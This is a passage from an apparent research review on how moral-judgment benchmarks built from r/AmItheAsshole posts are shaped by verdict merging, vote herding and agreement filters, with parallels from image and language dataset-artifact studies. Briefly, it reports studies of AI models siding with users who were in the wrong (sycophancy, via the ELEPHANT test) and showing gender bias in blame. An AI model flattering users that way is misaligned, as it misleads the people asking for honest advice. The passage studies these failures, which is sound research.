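None of these studies counts how many users tell a chatbot a long, one-sided story. The 7 percent in Baek and colleagues' data doesn't measure this, because a long, detailed story would fall under another style. They also looked only at opening messages, so they could miss a story told over several short messages.

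A direct count would require raters to read a random sample of private conversations in full. They would record whether the user mentions another person whose interests are at stake, describes what each side did, and asks who was right. If around 20 percent of conversations did all three, a sample of about 700 would be enough to estimate that share to within three percentage points. Anthropic's sample of requests for personal guidance already contains roughly 4,500 about relationships. If most of those were full accounts with a question about blame, the objection from legibility would be much weaker for relationship advice.

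That sample would not show how common messages like Nora's are, because Anthropic's classifier selected conversations in which people asked what they should do. Raters would need a sample drawn from all conversations, including the ones about plugs and polite emails. If one in a hundred involved a moral matter that the user never raised, raters would find about seven in 700 conversations and would have to read about 10,000 to find a hundred.

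## Ease of adjudication: how verdicts and agreement filters remove ambiguity

Adjudicability is how far a short verdict can settle a case. A simple measure of it is the share of judges who choose the most common verdict. A case that 97 of 100 judges call NTA is highly adjudicable, while one that splits 52 NTA to 48 YTA is not, even if the poster tells the story clearly.

Several steps in turning forum posts into a test set can remove a dispute's ambiguity. Forum users are asked to judge who is to blame, and their votes concentrate on a few comments. Researchers then merge the verdict codes or discard posts on which readers disagreed. Some of these steps exclude disputes that divided readers, while others include them with a clear answer that readers never agreed on.

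### From five verdicts to two

Nora and Tom need a timetable more than a ruling, but a verdict on r/AmItheAsshole can only assign fault. The forum has codes for quarrels without a single culprit, though readers seldom use them. In *Scruples*, Lourie, Le Bras and Choi (2020) counted the verdicts in individual comments. In *'Am I the Bad One'?*, Alhassan, Zhang and Schlegel (2022) counted the final verdicts on about 110,000 posts. *amitheasshole flairs*, a page of statistics from the forum's bot, covers final verdicts from November 2022 to early April 2023.

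| | NTA | YTA | NAH | ESH | INFO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments, 2018–19 (Lourie and colleagues) | 54.4% | 29.8% | 8.9% | 4.8% | 2.1% |
| Posts, 2020–21 (Alhassan and colleagues) | 71.1% | 17.3% | 7.1% | 4.5% | not counted |
| Posts, 2022–23 (*amitheasshole flairs*) | 72% | 16% | 5% | 4% | 2% |

NTA is more common among final verdicts than among comments. Readers may have become more lenient over the years, but a winner-takes-all rule would have the same effect. If 55 percent of the comments on every post were NTA, every final verdict could be NTA.

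Researchers often reduce the codes further. To get a yes-or-no question, Alhassan and colleagues counted ESH as YTA and NAH as NTA. *Intergroup Bias Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* (2026) uses the same scheme and drops comments coded INFO.

Merging verdict codes can make a disputed case look easy. Suppose 100 readers judge a quarrel between Nora and Tom, and 50 blame Tom, 46 blame nobody, and 4 blame Nora. The leading verdict has 50 percent under five codes, but if these are merged into two, for whether or not Nora is at fault, 96 percent agree that she is not. An assistant that told her Tom was behaving badly would be marked correct, although half of the readers disagreed. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that models' verdicts were least stable when the models had blamed no one, and a two-code test would miss any switch from blaming nobody to blaming the other party.

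### Early votes and the top comment

Readers also influence one another. Muchnik, Aral and Taylor (2013) measured this in *Social influence bias*, using a news site that *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* describes as similar in structure to Reddit. They randomly assigned more than 100,000 comments to start with an extra upvote, an extra downvote or neither. The extra upvote made further upvotes 32 percent more likely and raised final ratings by 25 percent on average. The extra downvote attracted more downvotes but also more upvotes, as if readers were correcting it, and the two effects roughly cancelled out.

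In *Science paper on Social Influence Bias*, a summary for general readers, Taylor (2013) explains that the false votes brought in more voters and also changed how the same groups of people voted. At least some of the herding was therefore a change of opinion.

On r/AmItheAsshole, the eventual top comment appeared an average of 14.5 minutes after the post, according to *amitheasshole flairs*, while the bot waits 18 hours before attaching a verdict. Early comments have more time to collect votes, and an early lead probably attracts more votes, so early readers may influence the reference answer, as they do the ranking of posts.

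An effect as large as the one in the experiment could not make a divided case look settled. If NTA comments would otherwise get 60 percent of the votes, giving them 25 percent more votes would raise their share only to 65 percent. But it could push a case past a strict agreement threshold, since a 94 percent share would rise to 95. The effect on the forum may be larger because popular comments appear near the top of the page, where more people see them.

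Goglia and colleagues also found evidence against simple conformity when they compared comments written before and after the bot displayed its verdict. Later commenters kept the verdict's general direction, positive or negative, but diverged from the specific verdict and gave fewer verdicts overall. Some presumably answered NAH where the forum had settled on NTA, a disagreement that disappears when researchers merge the two codes. This result is about comments written after the verdict, so it does not rule out herding in the votes that produced the verdict.

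Alhassan and colleagues used the top comment's verdict as the correct answer for every post. They started with about 175,000 posts and kept 110,000 after removing those with low scores or missing text. When comparing their models with people, they write that human performance "by construction is perfect", because they define the forum's verdict as correct. They concede that this ignores disagreement among commenters, and suggest that future models predict the share of votes for each verdict.

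### Scruples and ETHICS

Scruples, a dataset by Lourie and colleagues, and the ETHICS dataset were both released in 2020. They drew on the same forum but treated disagreement in opposite ways.

| | Scruples | Long items in ETHICS |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a vote | A comment | An upvote on a comment |
| Votes per post | Median of 8 | At least 100 |
| Minimum agreement | No rule | 95% |
| Reference answer | Shares of five verdicts | Wrong or not wrong |
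| Posts kept | 32,766 | About 11,000 |

For Scruples, Lourie and colleagues took posts from November 2018 to April 2019 and used automatic rules to remove deleted posts, moderators' posts and other unusable material. They checked a sample of 625 posts by hand and found that 56 percent were unusable, so the rules probably removed more than half of the downloaded posts. The remaining 32,766 posts had 626,714 verdicts. Lourie and colleagues kept all five verdict codes and had models predict how readers' verdicts were divided among them.

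They also estimated the best score anyone could get at naming the leading verdict on a post. They imagined an oracle that knows exactly how readers in general would divide on each post. They then treated the comments on a post as random draws from those true shares, estimated how the shares vary between posts, and averaged the score the oracle would get. On a scale from 0 to 1 that gives each verdict equal weight, the oracle would score about 0.71, compared with 0.49 for human judges and about 0.31 for the best model of the time. The oracle falls short of 1 because a typical post has eight comments, so the leading verdict on a divided case depends partly on who replies.

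The estimate assumes that commenters judge independently. The forum's reply box sits above the other comments, which helps, but commenters can still scroll down and read them before answering. If they copy one another, they will agree more than independent judges would, and the estimated ceiling will probably be too high.

Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020) built ETHICS to test whether models know moral rules that nearly everyone accepts. In *Aligning AI With Shared Human Values*, they state that their examples are "*not* ambiguous moral dilemmas". Most of the 130,000 examples came from paid writers. The long items in the commonsense morality section came from r/AmItheAsshole, and models had to say whether the narrator had clearly done something wrong.

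Hendrycks and colleagues removed highly sexual or political posts, then kept the remaining posts that had at least 100 votes and 95 percent agreement. They measured agreement by upvotes, so a post could pass even if most commenters disagreed with the winning verdict. For example, a post with one NTA comment at 1,900 upvotes and ten YTA comments at ten upvotes each would pass at 95 percent, although ten of the eleven commenters blamed the poster. The upvotes do represent many readers, but those readers saw the popular comment first.

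The ETHICS researchers then balanced the two labels, so the dataset has a much higher share of posters at fault than the forum does. They also set aside about 1,000 posts on which between 40 and 60 percent of votes went each way, to test whether models were less certain about these than about posts with clear agreement. Three models could often label the agreed posts correctly but could barely recognise the divided ones. Given one of each, they were less certain about the divided post 56, 58 and 69 percent of the time, where guessing would give 50.

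Both datasets are now mainly of historical interest. In 2020, researchers trained models on ETHICS before testing them, whereas *An Evaluation of GPT-4 on the ETHICS Dataset* (2023) prompted a chat model with the items and had to try a second prompt because results on the long stories were so poor. More recently, Russo and colleagues, and Sachdeva and van Nuenen, collected new posts instead of reusing either dataset. Both datasets have been public for six years, so current models' training data may include the items and their answers.

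### What a 95 percent rule does to a score

Suppose a researcher has 1,000 posts and a model that gives the leading verdict at the rates below. All the numbers are invented. The last column shows the average agreement in each row, which is how often a randomly chosen reader would give the leading verdict.

| Readers who chose the leading verdict | Posts | Model agrees | One reader agrees |
|---|---|---|---|
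| 95–100% | 250 | 96% | 97.5% |
| 80–95% | 300 | 88% | 87.5% |
| 65–80% | 250 | 75% | 72.5% |
| 50–65% | 200 | 60% | 57.5% |
| All posts | 1,000 | 81% | 80% |

A 95 percent agreement rule keeps only the 250 posts in the top row. The model's accuracy rises from 81 to 96 percent, although its answers are the same. Reweighting cannot undo this because every other row has a selection weight of zero. Builders of image tests such as ImageNet face a similar choice about photographs that people label inconsistently.

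The rule also raises the single reader's rate of agreement with the majority, from 80 to 97.5 percent. The model agrees with the majority slightly more often than a single reader does over all posts, but slightly less often on the filtered posts. A researcher who reports only the model's 96 percent on the filtered posts therefore overstates how often it will agree with the majority, and may also misjudge how it compares with a single reader.

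The minimum number of votes also matters. If 80 percent of all readers would answer NTA, eight independent comments will be unanimous about 17 percent of the time (0.8⁸), so a small sample lets many disputed cases pass as clear ones. With 100 independent votes, such a case would almost never reach 95 percent agreement. But requiring 100 votes also favours popular posts, which may be more dramatic.

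Sharma, Gaikwad and colleagues (2026) used a milder agreement filter in *Language Models Show a 'Women-Are-Wonderful' Effect in Blame Attribution*, keeping 11,270 posts on which at least 70 percent of readers agreed on NTA or YTA. They rewrote each post with every combination of a male or female poster and a male or female opponent. Switching one person's gender changed 5.2 to 19.1 percent of verdicts, depending on the model, and most of the changes favoured women.

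Sharma and colleagues used the filter to keep ambiguity from obscuring the effect of gender, which is reasonable when comparing versions of the same post. However, average agreement among readers was slightly lower on the posts where verdicts changed (84.2 to 86.5 percent) than on the rest (87.7 to 88.5 percent). Changing the gender might therefore have altered more verdicts on the divided posts they excluded.

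### The Moral Dilemma Dataset

Russo and colleagues kept cases that divided human judges and scored models at each level of agreement, which makes it possible to see what agreement filters hide. They started with 22,451 posts from July to December 2024, which had drawn 684,360 direct replies. GPT-4o-mini retold the posts, and they then asked it three times whether each retelling still resembled a post from the forum. They kept the 7.2 percent that it never flagged, which left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human judgments.

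This filter selects for posts that are unlike the forum's typical ones. These posts may be closer to ordinary requests than most posts are, or they may just be odd. The retellings seem to have kept the facts. One group of people read the originals and another read the retellings, and between 86 and 92 percent of the second group's answers about the main events matched the first group's most common answer.

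The balance of verdicts is less certain. An earlier version of the paper by Russo and colleagues reports 63 percent NTA and 27 percent YTA for the collected comments, while the version published in 2026 reports 63 percent YTA and 27 percent NTA for the final dataset. These figures add up to only 90 percent, though the dataset contains just those two verdicts. NTA is more common than YTA in every other count from the forum, so the 2026 version probably swapped the two figures by mistake.

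Russo and colleagues tested ten models. They measured error (Δ) as the gap between the share of people and the share of model replies that found the behaviour acceptable. It averaged 0.25 for the OpenAI models, about 0.28 for the better Claude models and 0.22 for a council that mixed replies from all ten. Models matched people well where at least 90 percent of people agreed. Where people were almost evenly divided, the error rose to about 0.34 for the OpenAI models and 0.30 for the council. In the earlier version, they add that models usually defaulted to "acceptable" in these cases.

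This is the most direct evidence that an agreement filter makes models look better than they are. A researcher who kept only the dilemmas with at least 90 percent agreement would have reported a close match with human judgment and missed the larger errors.

However, part of the pattern comes from how error is measured. A model that always sides with the majority has an error of 0.05 where 95 percent of people agree and 0.45 where 55 percent do. Lowering the randomness setting, which makes a model give the same answer more often, also raised the errors. At the minimum setting, GPT-4o-mini's average error rose from 0.25 to 0.34 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's from 0.29 to 0.41. The prompt required a choice between "acceptable" and "unacceptable", so a model couldn't answer that people would disagree. The results show that models take one side of divided cases much more consistently than a crowd does,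 but not that their judgment in those cases is worse than a thoughtful person's, since that person might also give the same answer every time.

The agreement levels may also be approximate. Each of the five bands, from 50–60 percent to 90–100 percent, contains 323 or 324 dilemmas. Bands of equal width are unlikely to have such similar counts by chance, so the researchers may have selected equal numbers for each band or ranked the dilemmas by agreement and split them into fifths. Either way, the bands would still go from least to most agreement.

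Some cases remain hard for models even when readers agree. Russo and colleagues measured the gap between models' and people's judgments of the original posts with KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The divergence was 0.12 where more than 90 percent of readers supported the narrator, and above 0.35 where more than 90 percent opposed the narrator. With the retellings, it fell to 0.14 for opposed narrators and did not change for supported ones. A filtered set of original posts will therefore overstate models' ability most if it consists mainly of NTA cases, and less if it has equal numbers of both verdicts, as ETHICS does.

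The models also gave a narrower range of reasons. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in explanations into 60 kinds, such as autonomy, care and honesty. The ten most common accounted for 81.6 percent of mentions by models and 35.2 percent of mentions by people. The gap in variety was widest on dilemmas that divided opinion, where people drew on more values and models used few.

### Whether a divided case can have a right answer

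Agreement filters can be defended on the grounds that a test needs right answers, which a divided crowd does not supply. If 52 percent of readers choose NTA, marking a model wrong for choosing YTA penalises it for agreeing with nearly half of them. Agreement is especially important for tests such as ELEPHANT, which uses posts with the verdict YTA to see whether assistants side with users who were in the wrong. If half of the readers had also sided with the user, an assistant's doing so would be weak evidence of a fault.

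The defence works for tests that score a single verdict, but a divided case can have a right answer of another kind. How readers divided is a fact, and a model can be right or wrong about it. Lourie and colleagues recommend scoring predictions with cross-entropy,

H = −Σ y log p

where y is the share of readers who chose a verdict, p is the probability the model gave it, and the sum runs over all the verdicts. Lower is better, and the lowest possible score comes from predicting the true shares. If readers divide 60 to 40, a model that predicts 60 to 40 scores 0.67, while one that predicts 99 to 1 scores 1.85. Under a simple accuracy score, both would get full marks.

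When a model gives NTA a probability of one half, this can mean that readers will split evenly, or that they will agree but either verdict is equally likely. Lourie and colleagues changed the last step of their models to represent these two cases separately, which slightly improved most of the predictions of the vote shares.

This approach, called distributional scoring, has its own weaknesses. It rewards a model for predicting the judgments of one forum's readers, including any tendency to follow each other. It is also sensitive to the number of votes. In the Moral Dilemma Dataset, each dilemma has an average of about 32 human judgments and as many model replies. Even a model equally likely to give either verdict would miss an even human split by about 7 percentage points on average, because 32 replies rarely divide exactly in half.

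As a remedy, Russo and colleagues propose recording which values people mention on each topic, drawing a different set for each reply, and telling the model to judge by that set. When they did this, the average error fell from 22 to 8 percentage points, and on divided dilemmas from 31 to 5. The 5-point figure is lower than chance variation should allow, so it needs checking. The general improvement is plausible, since varying the instructions should make the replies vary.

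But a user normally sees one reply, and would gain little from an assistant that blamed Tom in six conversations out of ten. Russo and colleagues therefore also combined several sets of values into a single explanation and asked 100 people to compare it with an ordinary one. Participants rated the combined version 0.35 points higher on a seven-point scale for reflecting several reasonable perspectives, but preferred it overall in only 51.6 percent of comparisons.

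Rubrics test the quality of a single reply more directly. MoReBench, a 2025 benchmark, pairs each moral scenario with expert-written criteria for what good reasoning about it should include or avoid. A rubric for Nora's quarrel might give points for recognising that both flatmates have a real constraint, asking whether Tom could wash at weekends, and suggesting a way to raise the subject. It might deduct points for calling Tom selfish based only on Nora's account. People who disagree about whether Tom is at fault could still agree on most of these criteria.

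Rubrics move the disagreement to the choice of criteria, which is made by a few experts instead of thousands of readers. A model may also gain points by listing as many considerations as possible, including some that Nora does not need. Distributional scoring is better for measuring how well a model predicts a community's judgments, but a rubric more directly measures the quality of its advice in cases like Nora's, provided that people with different moral views have checked the rubric.

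Divided cases are easy to find. Another forum, r/AITAFiltered, collects posts from r/AmItheAsshole on which readers disagreed. But its members choose which posts to share and probably favor the more interesting disagreements, so a random sample of posts with divided votes would be a better source.

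## What research on dataset artifacts found about scraped and filtered test sets

Scraped and filtered data misled researchers in computer vision and language processing long before anyone tested assistants on forum posts. Most of the best-known studies date from 2011 to 2020 and tested models far weaker than today's, so their accuracy figures are out of date. How collecting and filtering the data changed those figures still matters, though some of these effects depend on how researchers trained models at the time.

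### Telling datasets apart

In *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, Torralba and Efros (2011) took 1,000 images from each of twelve collections used in object recognition and trained a simple classifier to guess which collection a new image came from, a game they called Name That Dataset. The classifier was right 39 percent of the time, compared with 8 percent for random guessing. When they cut out only the cars from five collections, it was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent for random guessing. One collection tended to show cars from the side, and another tended to show racing cars.

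They then trained car classifiers on six collections and tested each on all six. On a scale from 0 to 100, the classifiers averaged 53.4 on their own collection and 27.5 on the others. But two of the classifiers trained to find people did better on other collections than on their own, because some of the others were very easy.

Newer image collections can still be told apart. *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias* reports that a modern network could identify which of three large collections a picture came from with 84.7 percent accuracy, compared with 33 percent by chance.

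Forum posts also seem to be recognisable. Russo and colleagues had a model retell them, and it still flagged most of its own retellings as resembling forum posts. This evidence would be stronger with a figure for how often the model wrongly flags stories from elsewhere.

Torralba and Efros also examined the images each collection used as examples of "not a car". When they pooled these images from all six collections, performance fell by about 20 percent for three popular collections, because the detectors misclassified some of the unfamiliar images as cars. A moral benchmark made only of forum disputes has a similar gap, because an assistant that found a moral problem in every ordinary practical question would lose no points.

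### Answering from half of the item

In natural language inference, a model takes two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and classifies whether the premise implies the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. To build SNLI, a large dataset for this task, researchers showed paid workers a premise and asked them to write a hypothesis for each of the three answers.

Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple word-based classifier on the hypotheses alone. It should have done no better than always guessing the most common answer, which is right 34.3 percent of the time, but it scored 67.0 percent. On MultiNLI, a more varied dataset, it scored about 53 percent, compared with 35 percent for always guessing the most common answer.

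The workers had taken shortcuts. To contradict a premise, they often wrote "nobody" or described someone as sleeping. To leave the question open, they added a purpose or a reason, which made those sentences longer. To write an implied sentence, they replaced "dog" with "animal", as the example in their instructions had done.

Gururangan and colleagues then split the test items into easy ones, which the classifier had answered correctly from the hypothesis alone, and hard ones, which it had not. The best full model they tested scored 93.4 percent on the easy items and 72.7 percent on the hard ones, and they concluded that such models relied heavily on artifacts. But a model using only the same cues would have got nearly all the hard items wrong, so 72.7 percent is also evidence of some real ability.

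Researchers call this kind of check a partial-input test. They give a model only part of each item, which should not be enough to answer it, and see whether the model does better than guessing from answer frequencies. *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference* (2018) applied the test to ten datasets and urged researchers to report it for every new one. According to *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets* (2019), on six of the ten, models given only the hypothesis did better than always guessing the most common answer.

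Replacing the workers with language models did not remove the problem. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) found that classifiers could also answer model-written items from the hypothesis alone. Classifiers trained on one model's items did much better on other models' items than on SNLI, which suggests that the models' writing shares some patterns. Benchmark makers who have a model retell forum posts run a similar risk, though retelling a post leaves the model less freedom than writing a sentence from scratch.

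Deleting the easy items does not reliably remove artifacts. Gururangan and colleagues point out that if a researcher removes every contradiction containing "no", the word becomes a sign of the other two answers. Each item with an artifact can still be correct, because the problem is in the mix of items, as with a selection effect.

### Partial inputs on forum posts

Lourie and colleagues chose forum posts for Scruples partly to avoid such artifacts, since no poster writes a story to fit an assigned verdict. They also tested for artifacts and found that stylistic features, such as punctuation, were almost no help in predicting the verdict. A classifier using only these features scored 0.162, compared with 0.161 for a baseline using only how common each verdict was and 0.49 for people.

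Single words were slightly more informative. The best classifier that only counted words scored 0.229, while BERT, a language model trained on the full posts, scored 0.216. The 2020 models performed far worse than people, so they could easily have missed cues that a current model would find.

Lourie and colleagues also had to keep the verdict from leaking into the story text. Posters sometimes edit a story after reading the comments, and an added line such as "Edit: fine, I'll apologise" would reveal the verdict. They therefore used the original text, which a bot saves in the comments, and discarded posts without a saved copy. Test sets scraped from the current text may include items that contain the answer.

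A test with the title alone would be just as simple, but nobody seems to have published one. *AITA Generating Moral Judgements of the Crowd with Reasoning* (2023) built training sets with and without titles, which can show what a title adds to a story but not how well it works alone. Even the full post was of limited use to older classifiers. In *Explainable Patterns for Distinction and Prediction of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (Stagkos Efstathiadis and Paulino-Passos, 2022), BERT was 62 percent accurate when predicting a post's verdict and 86 percent accurate when predicting a comment's verdict from the comment. In a sample with the forum's usual mix of verdicts, always answering NTA would be right more than 62 percent of the time.

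A model's success on titles alone would also be hard to interpret. One title in Scruples is about closing the door in a salesperson's face, and all seven commenters on that post sided with the poster. The title contains most of the case, so a model that answered correctly from it would not be exploiting an artifact. A fair comparison would be with people who had read only the same titles.

The poster's age and gender, which many posts state in a tag such as "29F", would make a better partial input because they should not determine who is at fault. *Analysis of Moral Judgement on Reddit* (2021) found that readers were more likely to blame posters who described themselves as men. *Moral Judgments in Online Discourse are not Biased by Gender* (2024) found no gender bias. Both could be right if men and women post about different conduct. Readers' gender may also matter, since *Intergroup Bias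 Predicts Expressions of Social Judgment and Empathy* found that commenters were 3.18 percentage points more likely to answer NTA ("not the asshole") when they shared the poster's gender.

A tag only has to correlate with the verdict to be an artifact, whatever the reason. Sharma and colleagues found that switching the gender changed up to 19 percent of models' verdicts.

Whether the cue would raise a score depends on how researchers balance the test set. If readers blame 30 percent of men and 20 percent of women, and equal numbers of each post, NTA is the best guess for both groups. Knowing the gender then adds nothing to the 75 percent that a model would get by always answering NTA. But if a researcher balances the set so that half of the posters are at fault, as Hendrycks and colleagues did for ETHICS, always answering NTA scores 50 percent, while blaming every man and no woman scores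 57 percent.

### Annotator agreement and the ImageNet replication

The closest parallel to a moral dataset filtered by agreement is ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes that was for years the main test of image recognition. Its makers searched sites such as Flickr for candidate photographs, then showed them in grids to paid workers and asked which contained a given object. The share of workers who picked a photograph is its selection frequency. The makers kept photographs that a convincing majority had picked.

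Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) repeated the procedure with 10,000 new photographs from Flickr, uploaded in a similar period. They asked at least ten workers about each image and matched the new set to the original on selection frequency. Every model did worse on the new photographs, mostly by 11 to 14 percentage points. The best model's accuracy fell from 82.9 to 72.2 percent.

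The drop was too large to be random error, which is about one point on 10,000 images. Researchers also did not seem to have tuned their models to the old test images over the years. If they had, the latest models should have gained little on the new images, but each point gained on the old set came with a gain of about 1.1 points on the new one.

Recht and colleagues then built two more test sets from the same candidates, using stricter rules about agreement. They reviewed all three by hand to remove wrong labels.

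| How they chose the new images | Average selection frequency | Change in average accuracy from the original test |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to the original images | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
| At least 0.7 for every image | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often picked in each class | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The choice of rule moved accuracy by about 14 points. The convolutional networks in the study spanned a similar range, excluding AlexNet (2012) and a few models designed to match it. A reader who saw only one of these test sets could have concluded that image recognition worked either much worse or better than previously thought, depending on the set.

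A rule that keeps forum posts with 95 percent agreement resembles the last row of the table, but disagreement can mean something different in the two cases. A photograph of a throne shows a throne even if four in ten workers miss it. When four in ten readers reject a verdict, they may have understood the quarrel and applied different standards. Strict filtering removes hard cases that have right answers, and when applied to quarrels it also removes some that may have none.

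### How noisy agreement misled the replication

Recht and colleagues had matched the old and new images on agreement, so the 11.7-point average drop was puzzling. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, traced most of it to the matching. Ten workers' choices give only a rough estimate of what share of people would pick an image. Unlike the old images, the new candidates had not already passed a filter, and most were harder to recognise. A high score for a new image was therefore more likely to be an overestimate than the same score for an old one.

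Engstrom and colleagues explain this with two piles of coins. Coins in one pile always land heads, and those in the other are fair. If every coin is flipped ten times, a few fair coins will land heads each time. These fair coins have the same record as the rigged ones, but they will behave differently on the next ten flips.

Engstrom and colleagues asked 40 new workers about each image. Workers picked the old images 85.2 percent of the time on average and the new ones 80.7 percent. Recht and colleagues had measured 71 percent for the old images and 73 percent for the new, so the new images had seemed slightly easier when they were harder. After correcting for the difference with a statistical model, Engstrom and colleagues estimated the unexplained accuracy drop at 3.6 points, plus or minus 1.5. Using five workers instead of ten in the original matching would have widened the drop from 12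 to 14 points, as one would expect if noise was the cause.

This correction removes much of the evidence that models fail on new images of equal difficulty. It strengthens the case about agreement, because a previously unnoticed difference in agreement accounts for about 8 of the 11.7 points.

The same mistake could affect checks for contamination. A researcher might compare a model's score on old forum posts, each with 100 votes, with its score on fresh posts that ten paid readers have judged, choosing only posts with 90 percent agreement from both. Say that the share of readers who side with the poster varies from post to post around one half, following the Beta(2, 2) distribution, a symmetrical hump. The best estimate of the true share for a post with k votes for the poster out of n is then

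(k + 2) / (n + 4)

This gives 88 percent for 90 votes out of 100 and 79 percent for 9 out of 10. The fresh posts really are more divided, so the model would probably score lower on them even if it had never seen the old ones. The researcher might wrongly attribute the lower score to the model having memorised the old threads.

### When rankings survive

The replication hardly changed the order of the models. The top model on the old ImageNet test came third on the new one, the fourth came first, and most others moved by at most two places. The relation between old and new accuracy remained linear after Engstrom and colleagues' correction, but its slope fell from 1.13 to 1.01, so there is little sign that better models lost less accuracy on the new test.

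Recht and colleagues offer a simple account of why an order might survive. Let each image have a difficulty, with mean μ and variance σ² across the test set, and let each model have a single skill level s. If difficulty follows a bell curve, and a model's chance of being right depends on its skill minus the difficulty, its accuracy is

Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the share of the curve below it. With σ = 1 and μ = 0, models with skills of 1.5 and 1.0 score 86 and 76 percent. If the average difficulty rises to 0.5, they score 76 and 64 percent. Filtering for agreement would lower μ and raise both scores, but the more skilled model would still be ahead.

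This depends on a single kind of skill determining how well models do on every question. Recht and colleagues present the account only as a possible explanation, and it would fail if one model were better on clear quarrels and another on ambiguous ones. Few language models changed rank in the tests by Li and by Zheng and Yang, which is broadly reassuring. But neither test used moral advice, where a model could plausibly be good at condemning obvious cruelty and bad at recognising that nobody is to blame.

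### Searching social media for abuse

Random samples of social media posts contain too little abuse to be useful for research on abusive language, at most about 3 percent of tweets by one estimate, so dataset makers look for places where abuse is common. Wiegand, Ruppenhofer and Kleinbauer (2019), in *Detection of Abusive Language*, examined six datasets and found that this search had left cues in the data. In a popular set of 16,165 tweets, collected with search terms likely to turn up abuse, many of the sexist tweets were about women commenting on football. The words most typical of abusive tweets in that set included "commentator", "football" and "sport".

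Wiegand and colleagues trained a classifier on this dataset and gave it 500 other tweets that mentioned football or sport. It flagged 70 percent as abusive, while a manual check found that at most 5 percent were. Removing 25 topic words from the original data lowered the classifier's score on that data from 80.5 to 74.7. Two accounts had also written more than 70 percent of the sexist tweets in the original data, and one account had written 99 percent of the racist ones, so a classifier could do well by learning their style.

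Most disputes on r/AmItheAsshole presumably come from different people, so a bias towards a few authors is unlikely. But a model could still learn a bias from the topics. If posters who write about weddings are nearly always in the right, the model could learn to side with anyone who mentions a wedding, including a bride who asks an assistant to help her uninvite her sister.

Razo and Kübler (2020), in *Investigating Sampling Bias in Abusive Language Detection*, objected that the six datasets came from different sites, which might explain the differences. They used two methods to draw samples of 20,000 posts from each of two large collections. One method took posts at random from a collection with extra abusive material, and the other took only posts on heated topics. The scores below combine how much of the abuse a classifier found with how often the posts it flagged were abusive.

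| Source of the posts | Random sample | Heated topics |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia discussion pages | 65.6 | 52.0 |
| Civil Comments, a commenting platform | 33.7 | 28.9 |

Razo and Kübler conclude that the source can matter more than the sampling method, and the table supports them. The two sources differ by 32 points for random samples, though different labelling may account for some of that. The sampling method still made a 14-point difference on Wikipedia. This suggests that drawing r/AmItheAsshole posts at random, instead of taking the most popular, would fix only part of the problem, since every post would still come from the same forum.

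*HateDay* (2024) tested hate speech detectors on a representative sample of one day's tweets and found that they performed much worse than on the usual academic test sets. Forum benchmarks lack this kind of comparison. Perspective, a widely used commercial tool, often did better on the representative sample than the academic classifiers that had beaten it on the older test sets. A main source of error was offensive but not hateful tweets, which were common among those the detectors rated most hateful.

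This is the best evidence here that a skewed test set can rank systems wrongly. The danger is probably smaller for assistants than this suggests, because academic classifiers had often trained on data much like the old test sets, which gave them an advantage on them. *HateDay* also found that detectors did better where academic datasets covered the targets of hate in realistic proportions, but the amount of data made no such difference.

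### Classifiers that move between platforms

In *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?*, Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze (2020) trained classifiers to recognise people with depression from their posts on one platform and found that they performed substantially worse on others. They also found confounding factors that could make a classifier look better than it was, and warned against labels based on indirect signs of depression.

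Later studies suggest that this loss is consistent but can be reduced. *Comparative Analysis of Neural Network Architectures* again found a consistent drop in performance between Reddit, Twitter and Facebook, even though its best model did very well on the combined data. *Improving the Generalizability of Depression Detection* (2022) reports that classifiers transfer better when they must rely on symptoms from a standard depression questionnaire, which limits how much they can rely on the way people write on a particular platform.

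The main contrary evidence comes from *Different Affordances on Facebook and SMS Text Messaging Do Not Impede Generalization* (2022), which compared Facebook posts and text messages by the same people. They shared more opinions on Facebook and sent more short confirmations by text, but models gave similar estimates of their mental health from both. Some of the performance loss that Harrigian and colleagues saw may therefore have come from different people using each platform, or from the labels, rather than from the change of setting.

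A person who writes differently to a forum than to an assistant may likewise be no harder for a model to judge. But a mental health estimate can draw on hundreds of messages, so a detail missing from one matters little. It matters more when the model has only one message, such as Nora's question about the timer plug.

### Assistants and their exposure to Reddit

The classifiers that relied on "nobody" or "football" were trained on one part of a dataset and tested on another, and any habits of the annotators or collectors were present in both. Researchers usually do not train an assistant on a moral benchmark before testing it, so it has not had the same chance to learn that benchmark's quirks. The car classifiers' fall from 53.4 to 27.5 is therefore a poor guide to how much an assistant's score would drop outside the forum.

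The effect of agreement is more likely to carry over, because it requires only that cases which divide people are also harder for models, whether or not a model has learned any cue. Russo and colleagues saw this pattern in general-purpose models they had not trained on their dilemmas.

Reddit text is also in AI assistants' training data, and Google has paid to license it, though AI companies seldom publish how much of their training text comes from there. A model may therefore have memorized a particular thread and its verdict. Russo and colleagues, and van Nuenen and Sachdeva, reduced this risk by using posts that were new at the time, but models released in late 2026 may well have trained on both sets of posts.

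A model could also learn the forum's patterns, such as how often posters are judged to be in the right and how a story sounds when readers will side against its author. Testing on new posts would not correct for this, because they follow the same patterns. The model would then have a milder form of the advantage that the old classifiers had on their own datasets. Some verdicts changed when van Nuenen and Sachdeva removed the forum's language, which fits this idea, though their experiment could not isolate the cause.

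A better test would include disputes that people never posted, such as Yudkin and colleagues' 510 accounts from a national sample. The same group of readers would judge these accounts and an equal number of forum posts. Comparing posts and accounts with similar levels of agreement, each measured with many votes, would keep differences in difficulty from distorting the result. If assistants then matched the readers clearly better on the forum posts, familiarity with Reddit would be a likely reason.

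## Do findings from forum posts carry over to real use? Sycophancy as the test

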